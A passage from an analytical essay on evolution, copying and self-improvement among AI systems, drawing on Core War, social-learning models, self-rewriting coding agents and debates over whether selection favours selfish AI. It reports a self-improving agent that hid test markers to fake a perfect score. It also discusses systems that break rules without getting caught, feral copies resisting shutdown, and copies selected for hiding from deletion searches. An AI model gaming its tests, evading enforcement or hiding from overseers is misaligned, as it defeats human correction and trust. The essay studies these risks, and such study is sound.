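Software may escape some of these biological penalties, and an experiment with competing programs gives a result more favourable to lumpenspace. Core War is a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors run in the memory of one virtual computer. A warrior wins by making its opponents crash, for example by overwriting their instructions. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used the language model GPT-4.1 mini to write and modify warriors, and a form of artificial selection to choose among them.

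They began by evolving a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, these specialists beat or tied with 96% of those warriors, but a typical specialist beat or tied with only 28%.

Kumar and colleagues then ran a longer contest in rounds, where each round's champion had to do well against all the earlier champions. They repeated this with 96 different starting warriors and tested the champions against 317 warriors written by people, which had played no part in the champions' evolution. Later champions beat or tied with more of these human-written warriors, and one of the best beat 80% of them.

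The champions from different runs also came to behave more alike, although their code remained as varied as before. The phages, by contrast, became more different when their enemies evolved. The convergence in Core War suggests that the game has something like a single best general strategy, and lumpenspace expects the same of intelligence in the wider world. But the convergence was weak and appeared only when Kumar and colleagues combined many runs.

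Change within each run slowed as the rounds went on. The design partly explains this, because each new champion made up a smaller share of the opponents than the last. The old champions also never adapted, so they could not respond to the newcomers the way the bacteria responded to phages.

Those fixed opponents may explain why the programs became more general. When each warrior had to beat only the latest champion, the runs contained many cycles in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Making warriors fight as many as ten earlier champions cut the number of cycles by 77%. Generality increased in both setups, but a strategy that works against everything is more useful when old threats never go away. Bacteria in a tube, by contrast, may waste resources on resistance to a phage that has died out.

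The experiment provides little evidence about the improvement share, because the warriors spent no resources on improvement. The language model did all of that work from outside the game, and the scoring didn't penalize warriors for being general. The model also stayed the same throughout. In preliminary tests, larger models didn't produce significantly better warriors, so a more intelligent designer was not an obvious advantage.

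### Learners and copiers

In all these races, each side had to find its own improvements. Many animals can instead copy what they see others do. Copying is still self-improvement, since the copier uses time or energy to become more capable, but it takes less of either to reach a given level of capability. If copying works well, the best improvement share will be lower for a copier than for an animal that finds its own improvements.

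The anthropologist Alan Rogers published a simple model of this choice in 1988. Learners work out the right behaviour for themselves, at some loss of fitness. Copiers avoid that loss by imitating a random member of the previous generation, but the behaviour they copy may no longer work.

Suppose the right behaviour is worth 10 units, working it out uses up 4, and in each generation there is a 10% chance that the environment changes enough to make all old behaviour useless. A learner always ends up with 6. The first copier in a population of learners has a 90% chance of getting 10, for an average of 9, so copiers spread.

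As they spread, they increasingly copy other copiers, and outdated behaviour survives for longer. If u is the chance of a change and q is the proportion of copiers, the fraction of copiers with the right behaviour settles at about

R = (1 − u)(1 − q) / [1 − (1 − u)q].

Copiers and learners do equally well when 10R = 6, which happens when five-sixths of the population are copiers. If more individuals copied, copiers would do worse than learners, so the proportion stays there. Copying helped the individuals who took it up early, but everyone now gets 6, the same as if nobody had ever copied.

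The proportion of copiers depends on how fast the world changes. With a 1% chance of change in each generation, about 98% of the population will be copiers. With a 30% chance, only 36% will be, and when the chance is above 40%, copying has no advantage.

Researchers at first saw copiers as parasites on the learners' work. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* notes that in later models, copying benefits whole populations as well as individuals under many conditions. A copier can, for example, imitate a successful individual, or copy first and experiment only when the result is poor. The same paper reports that people in several laboratory experiments copied too little to maximise their payoffs.

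### A tournament of strategies

Rogers's copiers imitated at random, so Luke Rendell, Kevin Laland and colleagues set up an open competition to find better ways to combine learning and copying, and published the results in *Science* in 2010. Entrants programmed simulated individuals in a world with 100 possible behaviours. Most behaviours were worth little and a few were worth a lot, and their values changed over time.

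In each round, an individual could do one of three things: try out an unfamiliar behaviour to learn its value, observe what others were doing, or use a behaviour it already knew. Only the third option earned anything. Individuals died at random, and those with higher average earnings were more likely to produce the replacements. A strategy therefore spread or disappeared depending on how well it divided an individual's time among the three options.

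The organisers received 104 entries. Strategies first competed in pairs, and the ten best then competed together under a wider range of conditions. Two Canadian graduate students, Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap, submitted the winner, discountmachine. It learned almost entirely by copying, gave less weight to older information, and tried to learn something new only when it estimated that the benefit would exceed the earnings lost in the meantime.

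As a result, it spent only a small part of its life learning. Strategies that spent many rounds learning better behaviours had too little time left to use them, like the plant that grows until the frost. Copying worked so well because the individuals being observed tended to use the best behaviour they knew, so even a careless observer usually saw something worth copying.

Programmers in competitions do much the same. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* examined contests in which entrants could see and reuse each other's code. At least half the lines were new in only 3.8% of entries. Half of all entries were more than 90% similar to the current leader, so entrants were mostly copying the best program and changing a small part of it. A better program didn't give its author a lasting lead, because everyone else could start from it.

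### Imitators in industry

Companies can't usually read each other's code so freely. The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter simulated competition with more limited copying in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). Their firms all made the same product, and profitable firms expanded. Some firms paid both to research new methods and to try to copy the best method in use, while others paid only to copy. Spending more on either raised the chance of success but never guaranteed it.

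The imitators often made higher profits than the innovators. They were usually a little behind the best method but didn't have to pay to find it. The innovators' survival depended partly on whether the largest imitators limited their own growth to keep prices up, which could let innovators earn enough to continue. Imitators that kept expanding tended to crowd them out.

Nelson and Winter's simulations show that a firm can be responsible for most of an industry's progress and still lose to firms that discover nothing. But Nelson and Winter chose how easy copying was, so the simulations don't establish who wins in a real industry.

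### Copying AI models

AI developers can copy each other by using published research, hiring each other's staff, and distilling each other's models. Meta used distillation to make small models from its own larger ones. A rival can distill a model without access to its code or weights by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers.

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported a comparison between learning by trial and error and copying a stronger model. It trained one version of a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever succeeds. It trained another on about 800,000 examples prepared with the help of its much larger R1 model. The version that copied R1 scored 73% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 47% for the one trained by reinforcement learning.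 DeepSeek added that going beyond the best existing models might still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

Imitation can also be shallow. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its confident style and at first impressed human raters, but gained little factual knowledge. A copier therefore needs a reasonably capable model to begin with, though with one it can gain a lot, as DeepSeek's result shows.

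The leading companies evidently think copying matters. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. This is one company's account of its competitors, and it doesn't show how much they gained from the exchanges.

Open models give a rough idea of how quickly rivals catch up. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models had trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. Copying explains only part of this short lag, since developers of open models also do original research. The true lag may be longer, because a model can do better on well-known tests than in ordinary use. But if most of a new capability is available for free within months, a company that spends heavily to develop it has only those months to profit from being the only one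 with it.

Open weights are also easier to copy than any biological trait. A company with no research staff can download a model and start selling access to it the same day. Its improvement share may be close to zero, leaving nearly all its resources for serving customers, which might suit a lineage at the low-priced end of the market.

### When copying can't keep up

Land has a good reply to this, which is that copiers need someone to copy. In Rogers's model, if everyone copies, the next change in the environment leaves the whole population with useless behaviour. Copying alone also doesn't take a lineage past the best example it can copy. And if the first system to reach some level of capability can shut out its rivals, a copier that would have reached it three months later gets nothing.

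A leader can also make itself harder to copy. It can hide the reasoning behind its models' answers, limit how many questions each customer may ask, or keep its best model for its own researchers so that rivals can't train on that model's answers.

The leader may also pull away simply by speeding up. If its capability doubles every D months and a copier is always L months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of

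2^(L/D).

If a copier trails the leader by six months and capability doubles every year, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as the copier. If better models speed up the leader's research until its capability doubles every three months, the same six-month lag makes the leader four times as capable. METR estimates that the rate of progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in the year to October 2026. A rival that stayed three months behind Anthropic throughout that year would be missing about twice as much progress at the end as at the beginning.

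A lag in months can therefore stay the same, or shrink a little, while the gap in capability grows. Faster progress also resembles faster change in Rogers's model, where copying becomes less useful because copied behaviour goes out of date sooner.

The lag can change, however. A developer that copies a good research model can use it to speed up its own research, including its work on copying, so followers can also get some of the feedback that helps the leader. How much they get depends on what the leader releases.

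Secrecy also costs a company money, because a model that only its own staff can use earns nothing from customers. The company needs that income, or investors who expect it later, to pay for research. A leader could keep a model to itself for a few months before selling it. This would add the same few months to every copier's lag, but also delay the income that pays for the leader's next model.

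## How software agents inherit and design improvements

Even a leader that hides its discoveries from rivals can pass them on to its own successors and copies. Organisms can do very little of this. A bumblebee that has learned to handle a new flower doesn't pass on the skill in its genes. Mutations arise regardless of what an organism needs, and a useful one in a bacterium doesn't help the cell beside it unless the two exchange genes. Each of these limits is weaker for software, so the best improvement share could be much higher for a lineage of programs than for guppies, flies or bacteria.

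### Agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the program around it that gives the model its tools and instructions. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), agents rewrite their own scaffolds while the language model stays fixed. An agent reads the records of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. If the copy can still edit code, it joins an archive of all the working versions. The system picks the next parents from this archive.

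After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems it was given from SWE-bench, a test of real software faults, compared with 20% for the first agent. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and had begun to try a problem several times and choose the best attempt. Each successful change passed directly to the next generation. Biologists call such inheritance Lamarckian, after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that animals could pass on traits they acquired during their lives.

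Designing a change in advance doesn't guarantee that it will help. In the best agent's lineage, scores twice fell below the parent's before rising again. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always modified the latest version, the results were worse, because a bad change handicapped later versions.

An improvement made with one language model can also help another. The best scaffold, which agents had developed using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19% to 59.5%.

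In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let agents learn from other lineages. An agent that has failed a task reads the record of another agent's attempt, works out what that agent did differently, and adapts the useful part to its own code. The full system raised accuracy on 60 programming exercises from 50.8% to 93.2%. Without the comparisons between lineages, it reached 74.6% with the same number of tests. The researchers did few repeat runs, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

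Borrowing useful features from other lineages speeds up improvement, but it also weakens selection for the lineages that improve most, because agents can acquire a feature without the habits that led to its discovery. Gene exchange among bacteria weakens selection for mutators in much the same way.

### One discovery, many copies

Suppose an agent can make itself 1% more efficient by spending 1,000 hours on research. It recovers those hours only after 100,000 hours of use. A single agent working day and night would need more than eleven years to reach that total, so the research is probably not worth doing, but a fleet of 10,000 copies would reach it in ten hours.

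Google already uses such small gains. Its AlphaEvolve system uses language models to propose changes to programs and automatic tests to select among them. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve sped up one important calculation by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. According to Google Cloud, the system also found a better way to schedule tasks in data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. If that discovery had taken 1,000 machine-hours, a fleet of a million machines would have recovered that much computing time in under nine minutes.

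A large fleet can therefore afford research that a single agent can't, but it needn't spend a larger share of its resources on it. Suppose a fleet has H hours of computing, spends R of them on research, and raises the output of each remaining hour in proportion to R^a. Its total output is then proportional to

(H − R)R^a,

which is highest when R/H = a/(1 + a). If a is 0.1, the best share is about 9%, whether the fleet has 100,000 hours or 100 million. (This is the share that the earlier growth model gave for β = 10, because a is 1/β.) If the worthwhile discoveries run out, the share falls as the fleet grows. Ten discoveries that take 1,000 hours each would use 1% of a million hours but only 0.01% of 100 million.

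lumpenspace ranked upgrading above copying, but a lineage that has already made many copies gets far more out of each upgrade, so copying can be what makes further research worthwhile. The copies do share their mistakes as well as their discoveries, and a faulty change can reach all of them at once.

### Three ways to adapt

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, calculated how much faster a population adapts when it can inherit what it learns and search for improvements. In their model, each individual takes one of two actions, and only one action succeeds in each generation. Individuals that chose it have m offspring, and the others have none. If the first action succeeds with probability p, and a fraction f of a lineage takes it, the lineage's long-run growth rate is

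log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

The rate is highest when f equals p. A lineage whose members all took the action more likely to succeed would die out the first time that action failed, because they all face the same conditions.

Lo and Zhao then suppose that p changes permanently from 0.4 to 0.6. Almost the whole population still behaves in the way that suited the old environment, and grows about 8% less per generation than it could. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the way that suits the new environment. The table shows how long three kinds of evolution take, on average, to eliminate 99% of the loss in growth rate.

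| Kind of evolution | What can change | Long-run rate of adaptation | Generations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | The lineages' shares of the population | 0.16 | 145 |
| Lamarckian | Also behaviour, through inherited learning | 0.21 | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | Also behaviour, through search | 0.82 | 6.2 |

In the Darwinian case, each lineage keeps its behaviour, and the better one gradually displaces the other. The rate is 2Δ, where Δ is the better lineage's growth advantage, about 0.08 here. Most of the 145 generations pass while the better lineage is still rare. If it started ten times rarer, adaptation would take about 28 generations longer. If no lineage had the right behaviour, the population would never adapt, because the model leaves out mutation.

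In the Lamarckian case, the poorer lineage learns, and each generation closes a fraction λ of the remaining gap between its behaviour and the best one. The loss of growth is roughly proportional to the square of this gap, so it decays exponentially at a rate of about −2 log(1 − λ) per generation. With λ at 0.1, the gap shrinks by 10% in each generation and the loss by about 19%. The lineage can improve this way even if no agent starts with the best behaviour.

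Inherited learning can also be slower. When λ is only 0.01, the Lamarckian population takes 223 generations, longer than the Darwinian one. The poorer lineage learns enough to weaken selection against it, but too little to close the gap quickly through learning alone.

In the agent-directed case, the poorer lineage also searches. In each generation it produces n variants of itself, each of which closes a random fraction of the gap, up to ρ. An evaluator picks the best variant, which then learns as before. Lo and Zhao call ρ the difficulty parameter, although a higher value means an easier problem. In the table ρ is 0.5, and producing just one variant per generation cuts the time from 22 generations to about 6.

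### How many variants are worth testing

Let κ be the rate from learning alone. Testing n variants in each generation raises it to κ + 2Gₙ, where Gₙ is the average gain from the best of them. For the easiest problems, where ρ is 1, the gain is

Gₙ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n,

which grows roughly like log n. It has no upper limit, but each variant adds less than the one before. With λ at 0.2, going from 5,000 variants to 10,000 raises the rate by only about 7%.

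If ρ is below 1, the gain cannot exceed −log(1 − ρ), however many variants the agent tests. With ρ at 0.5, the first variant adds 0.61 to the rate, and an unlimited number would add only 1.39.

An agent that has to pay for its variants should therefore stop at some point. Suppose that a generation of learning costs one unit and each variant costs c. The long-run cost of adapting is then proportional to

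C(n) = (1 + cn)/(κ + 2Gₙ).

The table shows C(n) for a learning rate of 0.2, which makes κ about 0.45, and a ρ of 1.

| Variants (n) | C(n) if a variant costs 0.5 | C(n) if a variant costs 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 1.44 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 4.71 | 0.55 |

The best number of variants is two at the higher price and nine at the lower one. The agent searches more at the lower price, but search makes up a smaller share of its spending, 31% compared with 50%. Lo and Zhao also prove that the best number never rises when an agent learns faster or the problem gets harder. On a hard enough problem, an agent should rely on learning alone.

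Lo and Zhao compare this agent with one that maximizes only its speed of adaptation, regardless of the resources used. Each extra variant speeds up adaptation a little, so no finite number is best, and the agent should test as many as its resources allow. At the lower resource use per variant, an agent that tests 100 variants adapts about 1.8 times as fast as one that tests nine, but uses about 2.3 times the resources to achieve the same amount of adaptation.

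In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents working in parallel had produced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time under a smooth external force. According to the company, the agents reached the proof in about 88 hours and spent another 17 writing it in a computer-checkable form. Spending on this scale makes sense when speed matters far more than cost and the agents can work in parallel. If they had to test variants one after another, each generation would take longer, and the number of variants that gave the fastest adaptation would also be the cheapest.

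The speed-maximising agent closely resembles a relentless self-improver. It has no reason to stop searching, but only because Lo and Zhao let it ignore the resources its search uses. A lineage competing for a limited supply of computing can't ignore them. Even the cost-minimising agent faces less pressure than a real competitor, because the resources it uses for search never reduce the number of offspring it has. Lo and Zhao's results therefore show how fast a lineage can adapt, but they can't establish the best improvement share.

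### Improving towards the wrong target

So far, the evaluator has always picked the variant that was truly best, but Lo and Zhao also consider one that selects for the wrong behaviour. The agent then approaches the wrong target just as fast as it would have approached the right one. Its measured performance keeps improving while part of the real loss never goes away, and testing more variants only gets it to the wrong target sooner.

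Selection can still correct the population if another lineage has the right behaviour, but this may take a very long time. Suppose the best value of f is 0.60 and the evaluator's target is 0.55. The lineage with the right behaviour grows only about 0.5% faster per generation. Starting from one individual in 10,000, it would take roughly 1,800 generations to make up half of the population. A slightly wrong evaluator can therefore misdirect a lineage for much longer than a badly wrong one, although it does less harm in each generation.

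Self-improving agents face this problem in practice because they have to judge their changes by some test. Lo and Zhao describe a case from the Darwin Gödel Machine in which the test looked for agents that falsely claimed to have used a tool. One agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers the test relied on, without fixing the fault. Land and lumpenspace assume that a system devoted to intelligence will become more intelligent, but it could just as easily get better at whatever it uses to measure intelligence.

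The model is highly simplified. Its environment changes only once. Variants can be more or less helpful but never harmful, whereas real agents sometimes break their own code. The learning rate, the difficulty, the number of variants and the evaluator also stay the same across generations, so an agent never gets better at improving itself.

Researchers have begun to build systems without some of these restrictions. In *Hyperagents* (2026), agents can rewrite the procedure that proposes and applies their modifications, which the original Darwin Gödel Machine kept fixed. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), the evaluators evolve along with the agents they score, and outside judgements, such as grades for mathematical proofs, keep the evaluators from drifting too far. Better search could make Lo and Zhao's rates rise over time, which is the feedback Land emphasises. But if the evaluators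 didn't improve as well, better search would also move a lineage towards a wrong target faster.

### Why the fittest design may not win

Lo and Zhao follow a population towards a behaviour already known to be best. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, asks what happens when each program designs the next and nobody knows where the process will lead. Harris starts from a result about ordinary evolution by the statistician Ronald Fisher. If offspring are identical to their parents, average fitness rises in each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average. For example, if half of a population has a fitness of 1 and the other half 3, the average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the next generation's average is 2.5.

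Fisher's rule no longer holds once offspring differ from their parents. Fitness can be pictured as the height of a landscape in which nearby points are similar designs. The offspring of a design on a tall, narrow peak easily fall off it, while those of a design on a lower but broader hill usually land almost as high as their parent. Designs on the broad hill can therefore outcompete those on the peak, which biologists call the survival of the flattest. Harris notes that experiments with viruses have confirmed this.

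Harris gives a formula for a smooth, rounded peak of height f_max. If mutation affects two traits, a population living there grows by a factor of

2f_max / [2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)]

per generation, where ν is the square of the typical size of a mutation divided by the square of the peak's width. A peak of height 10 that is no wider than a typical mutation has a ν of 1, and gives a growth factor of about 3.8. A peak of height 6 that is ten times as wide has a ν of 0.01, and gives about 5.4. The lower peak wins by a large margin.

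For a self-modifying program, a narrow peak would be a finely tuned design that almost any change makes worse. A lineage that changes itself heavily in every generation would do better with a lower-performing design that still works after a bad edit. Designed changes should fail less often than random ones, which reduces this problem. But a broken agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine can no longer edit code, so it can't produce descendants.

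### A one-way tree of programs

Biological mutations are small, and later ones can approximately reverse them, but Harris expects AI designs to change so much, even in one generation, that a lineage will almost never return to an earlier one. The model therefore represents evolution as a tree that branches in one direction. Each program has some probability of designing each possible successor, and its fitness is the amount of computing that people allot to its descendants.

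In such a tree, average fitness does not have to rise. Suppose every program designs exactly one successor, which is worse than its parent. Selection then has no alternatives to act on, so fitness can fall to zero. An intelligent program might still design a worse successor because, as Harris points out, a temporary decline could be a necessary step towards a much better design. The two dips on the way to the best agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine are small examples.

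To work out which programs win in the long run, Harris looks at their descendants. If Z(t) is the number of descendants a program has after t generations, its lineage exponent is the value that

Z(t)^(1/t)

approaches as t grows. This is the average factor by which the lineage multiplies in each generation.

Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its later descendants have a fitness of 1.1, while program B has a fitness of 1 but its descendants have a fitness of 1.2. A's lineage starts with three times as many members, but B's is larger 13 generations later and eventually makes up nearly the whole population. Harris proves that this happens whenever one of two competing groups steadily multiplies at a higher long-run rate than the other.

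Harris's main example is a tree in which every program has two equally likely successors, one better and one worse. The first program has a fitness of 1. The first step raises or lowers this by 1/2, the second by 1/4, the third by 1/8, and so on, so fitness stays between 0 and 2. A program's lineage exponent is the highest fitness its descendants can approach.

The first program therefore has an exponent of 2, and so does its better successor, whose fitness is 1.5. The worse successor has a fitness of 0.5 and an exponent of 1, because even a perfect run of improvements (0.75, 0.875 and so on) cannot take its descendants past 1. Any step that reduces fitness permanently lowers the limit for that lineage. Every lineage that takes such a step shrinks toward zero as a share of the population, leaving only the line that improves at every step.

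### Selection for good designers

These results support Land's view better than anything in the biology of brains or learning does. Selection in Harris's model favors programs whose descendants succeed, and a program's success depends partly on its ability to design good successors. Nobody needs to select for that ability deliberately, because its effects build up over the generations.

The ability to produce better descendants is also different from being good at present tasks. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) measured how well a coding agent's own test score predicted the best score among its descendants. In two earlier self-improving systems, the correlation was only between 0.27 and 0.44. They instead judged each agent by the average success of its whole lineage so far. For this measure, they removed the results most directly connected to the outcome they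 were predicting and gave more weight to agents with more test results. The correlation was 0.78 on SWE-bench problems and 0.63 on another set of programming exercises.

Choosing parents this way also produced slightly better agents. The best one solved 34 of 60 SWE-bench problems, compared with 32 for the Darwin Gödel Machine under the same conditions. A difference of two problems is weak evidence, but the new method also used less than half the computing time. A competition that rewarded only current performance could easily eliminate the lineages with the best prospects.

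Still, the lineage exponent depends on how many descendants a program has, so designs for successors that never run do not count towards it. If every program in one generation of a lineage has a fitness of zero, the lineage ends, however good its next design would have been. Harris's result therefore favours an ability to improve, but it does not imply that a lineage should use that ability as much as possible.

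### Why some copies should stay the same

Harris next looks for conditions that would guarantee rising fitness. It isn't enough for each program to have some minimum probability, η, of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. The population's long-run growth factor is then at least η times the highest fitness any program can reach, but average fitness may go up and down forever. If η is 0.1 and the highest fitness is 2, the guaranteed factor is only 0.2, which would allow the population to shrink by 80% per generation.

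A stricter condition, which Harris calls η-locking, does work. It requires every program to have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness as the original and only ever makes more locked copies. Harris proves that under this condition, if there is an upper limit to the fitness programs can reach, average fitness converges to that limit and nearly all programs end up close to it.

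Locked copies preserve the improvements a lineage has already made. When an unlocked program designs a poor successor, its locked copies keep multiplying at the old rate. Unlocked programs can keep exploring, and whenever one finds a better design, it leaves locked copies of that too.

In the long run, the locked copies take over the population. Suppose η is 0.1 and a lineage has reached a fitness of 2, with no improvements left to find. The locked copies double each generation. The unlocked programs also have a fitness of 2, but a tenth of their offspring are locked, so their number grows by a factor of only 1.8. Their share of the lineage falls to 12% after 20 generations and to about 0.5% after 50. To keep up, unlocked programs would have to be at least 11% fitter than the best locked copies, which becomes impossible as fitness nears its upper limit.

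The proof that self-designing programs reach the highest possible fitness therefore depends on some of them ceasing to redesign themselves, and those programs win. This agrees with the earlier result that the best improvement share drops to zero at a hard ceiling, apart from upkeep. A relentless self-improver that never left an unchanged copy would not meet Harris's condition. It might still do well, because locking is sufficient but not always necessary for success. In the tree with two successors, for instance, fitness approaches 2 without locking.

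Land's position is stronger if fitness has no upper limit. A new unlocked program can then be so much fitter than its predecessors that it outgrows all the locked copies they left, and this can happen repeatedly. But average fitness can grow without limit even when most of the population is useless at any given time. Harris describes a case in which each leading program leaves some locked copies and one or more better successors, while most of its offspring have a fitness of zero.

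The locking result also assumes that a locked copy's fitness never changes. In an arms race, a winning design may start losing as its rivals improve, so a lineage of locked copies would fall behind, much as Rogers's copiers do when their environment changes. The sensible amount of locking would then depend on how quickly old designs become obsolete. The Darwin Gödel Machine is less restrictive, since its archive keeps old versions available without preventing later changes to them.

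Harris's programs also can't communicate, form alliances or change how they design successors in response to what their rivals do. One lineage can't borrow ideas from another, although such borrowing made a large difference to the agents Liu and colleagues built. Harris also assigns each program a fitness without modelling how it divides its resources between research and everything else. A program that devoted fewer resources to designing its successor and more to work that brings in computing might get more computing now but a worse successor later, and the model doesn't show which effect would be larger.

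## Who or what selects among AI systems

Harris measured a program's fitness by the computing resources that people allot to its descendants, so people decided which programs succeeded. The same is largely true of AI systems today. Companies choose which models to release and retire, and customers determine which earn enough to keep running. Customers want ability, low prices, speed and privacy. They have no reason to care what share of its resources a system devotes to improving itself, so that share affects selection only through its effects on things people want.

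That complicates Land's argument, because a breeder can favor a trait that would be useless in the wild or eliminate one that would be very useful there. Researchers disagree about how much control people have over which AI systems spread, and about how close they are to losing it.

### Competition between firms and armies

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that human control is weaker than it looks. He expects companies and armies to give AI systems more and more authority, because those that check every decision will lose to rivals that don't. The systems will vary, since users will give them different goals and constraints. Some will earn more or fight better than others, and developers with weaker designs will copy the stronger ones. Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection will then hold. Hendrycks also expects evolution to be fast, because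 millions or billions of AI generations could fit into one human lifetime.

Hendrycks thinks this process will favour selfish systems, meaning ones that pursue their own interests with little regard for people. Suppose one system has the rule never to break the law, and another has the rule not to get caught breaking it. The second can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when it would benefit and not get caught, so it should usually do better.

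How much a system gains by breaking rules depends on enforcement. Suppose that breaking a rule earns an extra $10 and that inspectors catch one offence in ten. A system that breaks the rule at every chance will out-earn an honest one only if the fine is below $100. If a more intelligent system chose its moments so well that inspectors caught only one offence in a hundred, the fine would have to exceed $1,000 to make cheating unprofitable. More intelligent systems therefore gain more from being weakly constrained, unless enforcement improves too.

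Hendrycks also predicts that the systems least constrained by their programmers will improve fastest and drift furthest from what the programmers intended. In this argument, improvement spreads because it helps a system compete, which supports the modest claim that some self-improvement increases fitness. Hendrycks gives no reason for the improvement share to approach one, and allows in an appendix that extreme power-seeking can reduce fitness.

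### What dog breeding shows

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, point out that Lewontin's conditions also hold for dogs. Dogs differ in temperament, puppies resemble their parents, and breeders decide which dogs have puppies. In many breeds they have favoured obedience, and they often kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from breeding. The resulting dogs are close to the opposite of selfish, so meeting Lewontin's conditions isn't enough to make AI systems selfish.

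Biologists usually call a species domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI systems are still domesticated by this test, because people decide which ones to develop and release. Domestication doesn't guarantee safety, since people can select for dangerous traits. Breeders selected some fighting dogs for viciousness, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill.

Boudry and Friederich borrow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In typical Darwinian evolution, small undirected changes pass from parents to offspring, and nobody plans the outcome. AI engineers, however, make large changes with some idea of their effects, and take ideas from rival lineages. Most importantly, people choose which systems survive. Even if the changes were random, a breeder who knew what to look for could steer the population.

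Boudry and Friederich argue that competition need not force AI developers to select for traits they would otherwise avoid. They cite the history of aviation, in which airlines competed fiercely and flying became much safer. Passengers cared about safety, regulators demanded it, and failures could ruin a company. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed the airline's poor security and led to legal settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. They grant that AI will be harder to regulate, because it has far more uses than an aeroplane and engineers understand its inner workings less well. But animal breeders produced docile animals for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes.

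Boudry and Friederich's reassurance is conditional. If AI systems copied themselves and competed for resources without supervision over many generations, they would expect the systems to become selfish and resist being switched off. They call such systems feral and consider them a grave danger. They can't rule out that someone will release one by accident or set up such a competition deliberately.

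On their view, a system that improves itself would plan its own evolution according to explicit criteria. Its future would then depend on what it wanted, and blind selection would play little part even if people had lost control. This is a problem for Land, who needs competition to determine what such systems want. But planning doesn't end selection among the planners. If a hundred systems each design their own successors and some plans lead to more copies than others, the lineages with more copies will become common, as in Harris's model.

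When companies control which AI systems are reproduced, the competition shifts to the companies, and customers, investors and regulators affect how profitable research is. A company can put a tenth of its computing into research to improve its systems, or nine-tenths, but if one of those choices leads to bankruptcy, competition has selected against that choice. Similarly, a greyhound breeder decides which dogs to mate, but a kennel that produces slow greyhounds will lose customers to one that produces fast ones.

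People could also breed relentless self-improvers on purpose. Developers want AI systems that can do AI research, and may reward that ability more than anything else. The resulting systems would still be domesticated. Their high improvement share would reflect what the developers wanted and could afford, and would not show that a high share wins in every environment.

### Breeders and ecosystems

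In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Its abstract distinguishes two ways AI systems could evolve. In breeder selection, people set the criteria and control which systems reproduce. In ecosystem selection, systems reproduce in an open environment without that control, and those that spread best become common. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that ecosystem selection reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple programs.

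HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* suggests that breeding AI could weaken the breeders' control. A figure caption contrasts AI with cows. Farmers select cows for milk, and giving more milk doesn't help a cow escape, but developers will probably select AI for cognitive ability, which may help a system evade control.

Attempts to remove escaped AI systems could select for those that are harder to remove, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose defenders repeatedly search for stray copies of a program, and each search deletes 99% of ordinary copies but only half of those that hide well. If one copy in 10,000 hides well at the start, those copies make up about 0.5% of the survivors after one search, 20% after two and 93% after three.

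This is selection for hiding, and it isn't clear how much intelligence hiding takes. A program that fits on any laptop can hide in more places than one that needs a rack of data-centre chips. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry themselves give the example of the rabies virus, which has no brain but changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. lumpenspace expects intelligence to win across niches, but many simple programs that exploit clever ones could also survive in the ecosystem lumpenspace describes.

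In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry doubts that greater ability makes a system harder to control. Developers have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades, and the programs have become no harder to control. The comparison is limited because a chess program has no information about the people who can switch it off. Boudry and Friederich's own paper reports that developers are widely expected to build systems with such information because it will make the systems more powerful.

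Another disagreement concerns open models. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that when anyone can copy and modify a model, its evolution looks more like ecology than breeding. Boudry replies that it is still breeding when many people do the selecting. Medieval farmers produced many varieties of crops without a central plan, and people have bred dogs for many different traits. When so many people select for different things, a single type of AI system is less likely to win everywhere.

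That reply matters for self-improvement too, because a hospital, a hobbyist and an army may each favour a different balance between price and ability, and so indirectly a different improvement share. Usage data from OpenRouter and Azure suggest that most buyers don't want the most capable system available. If they all did, Boudry's point would be much weaker.

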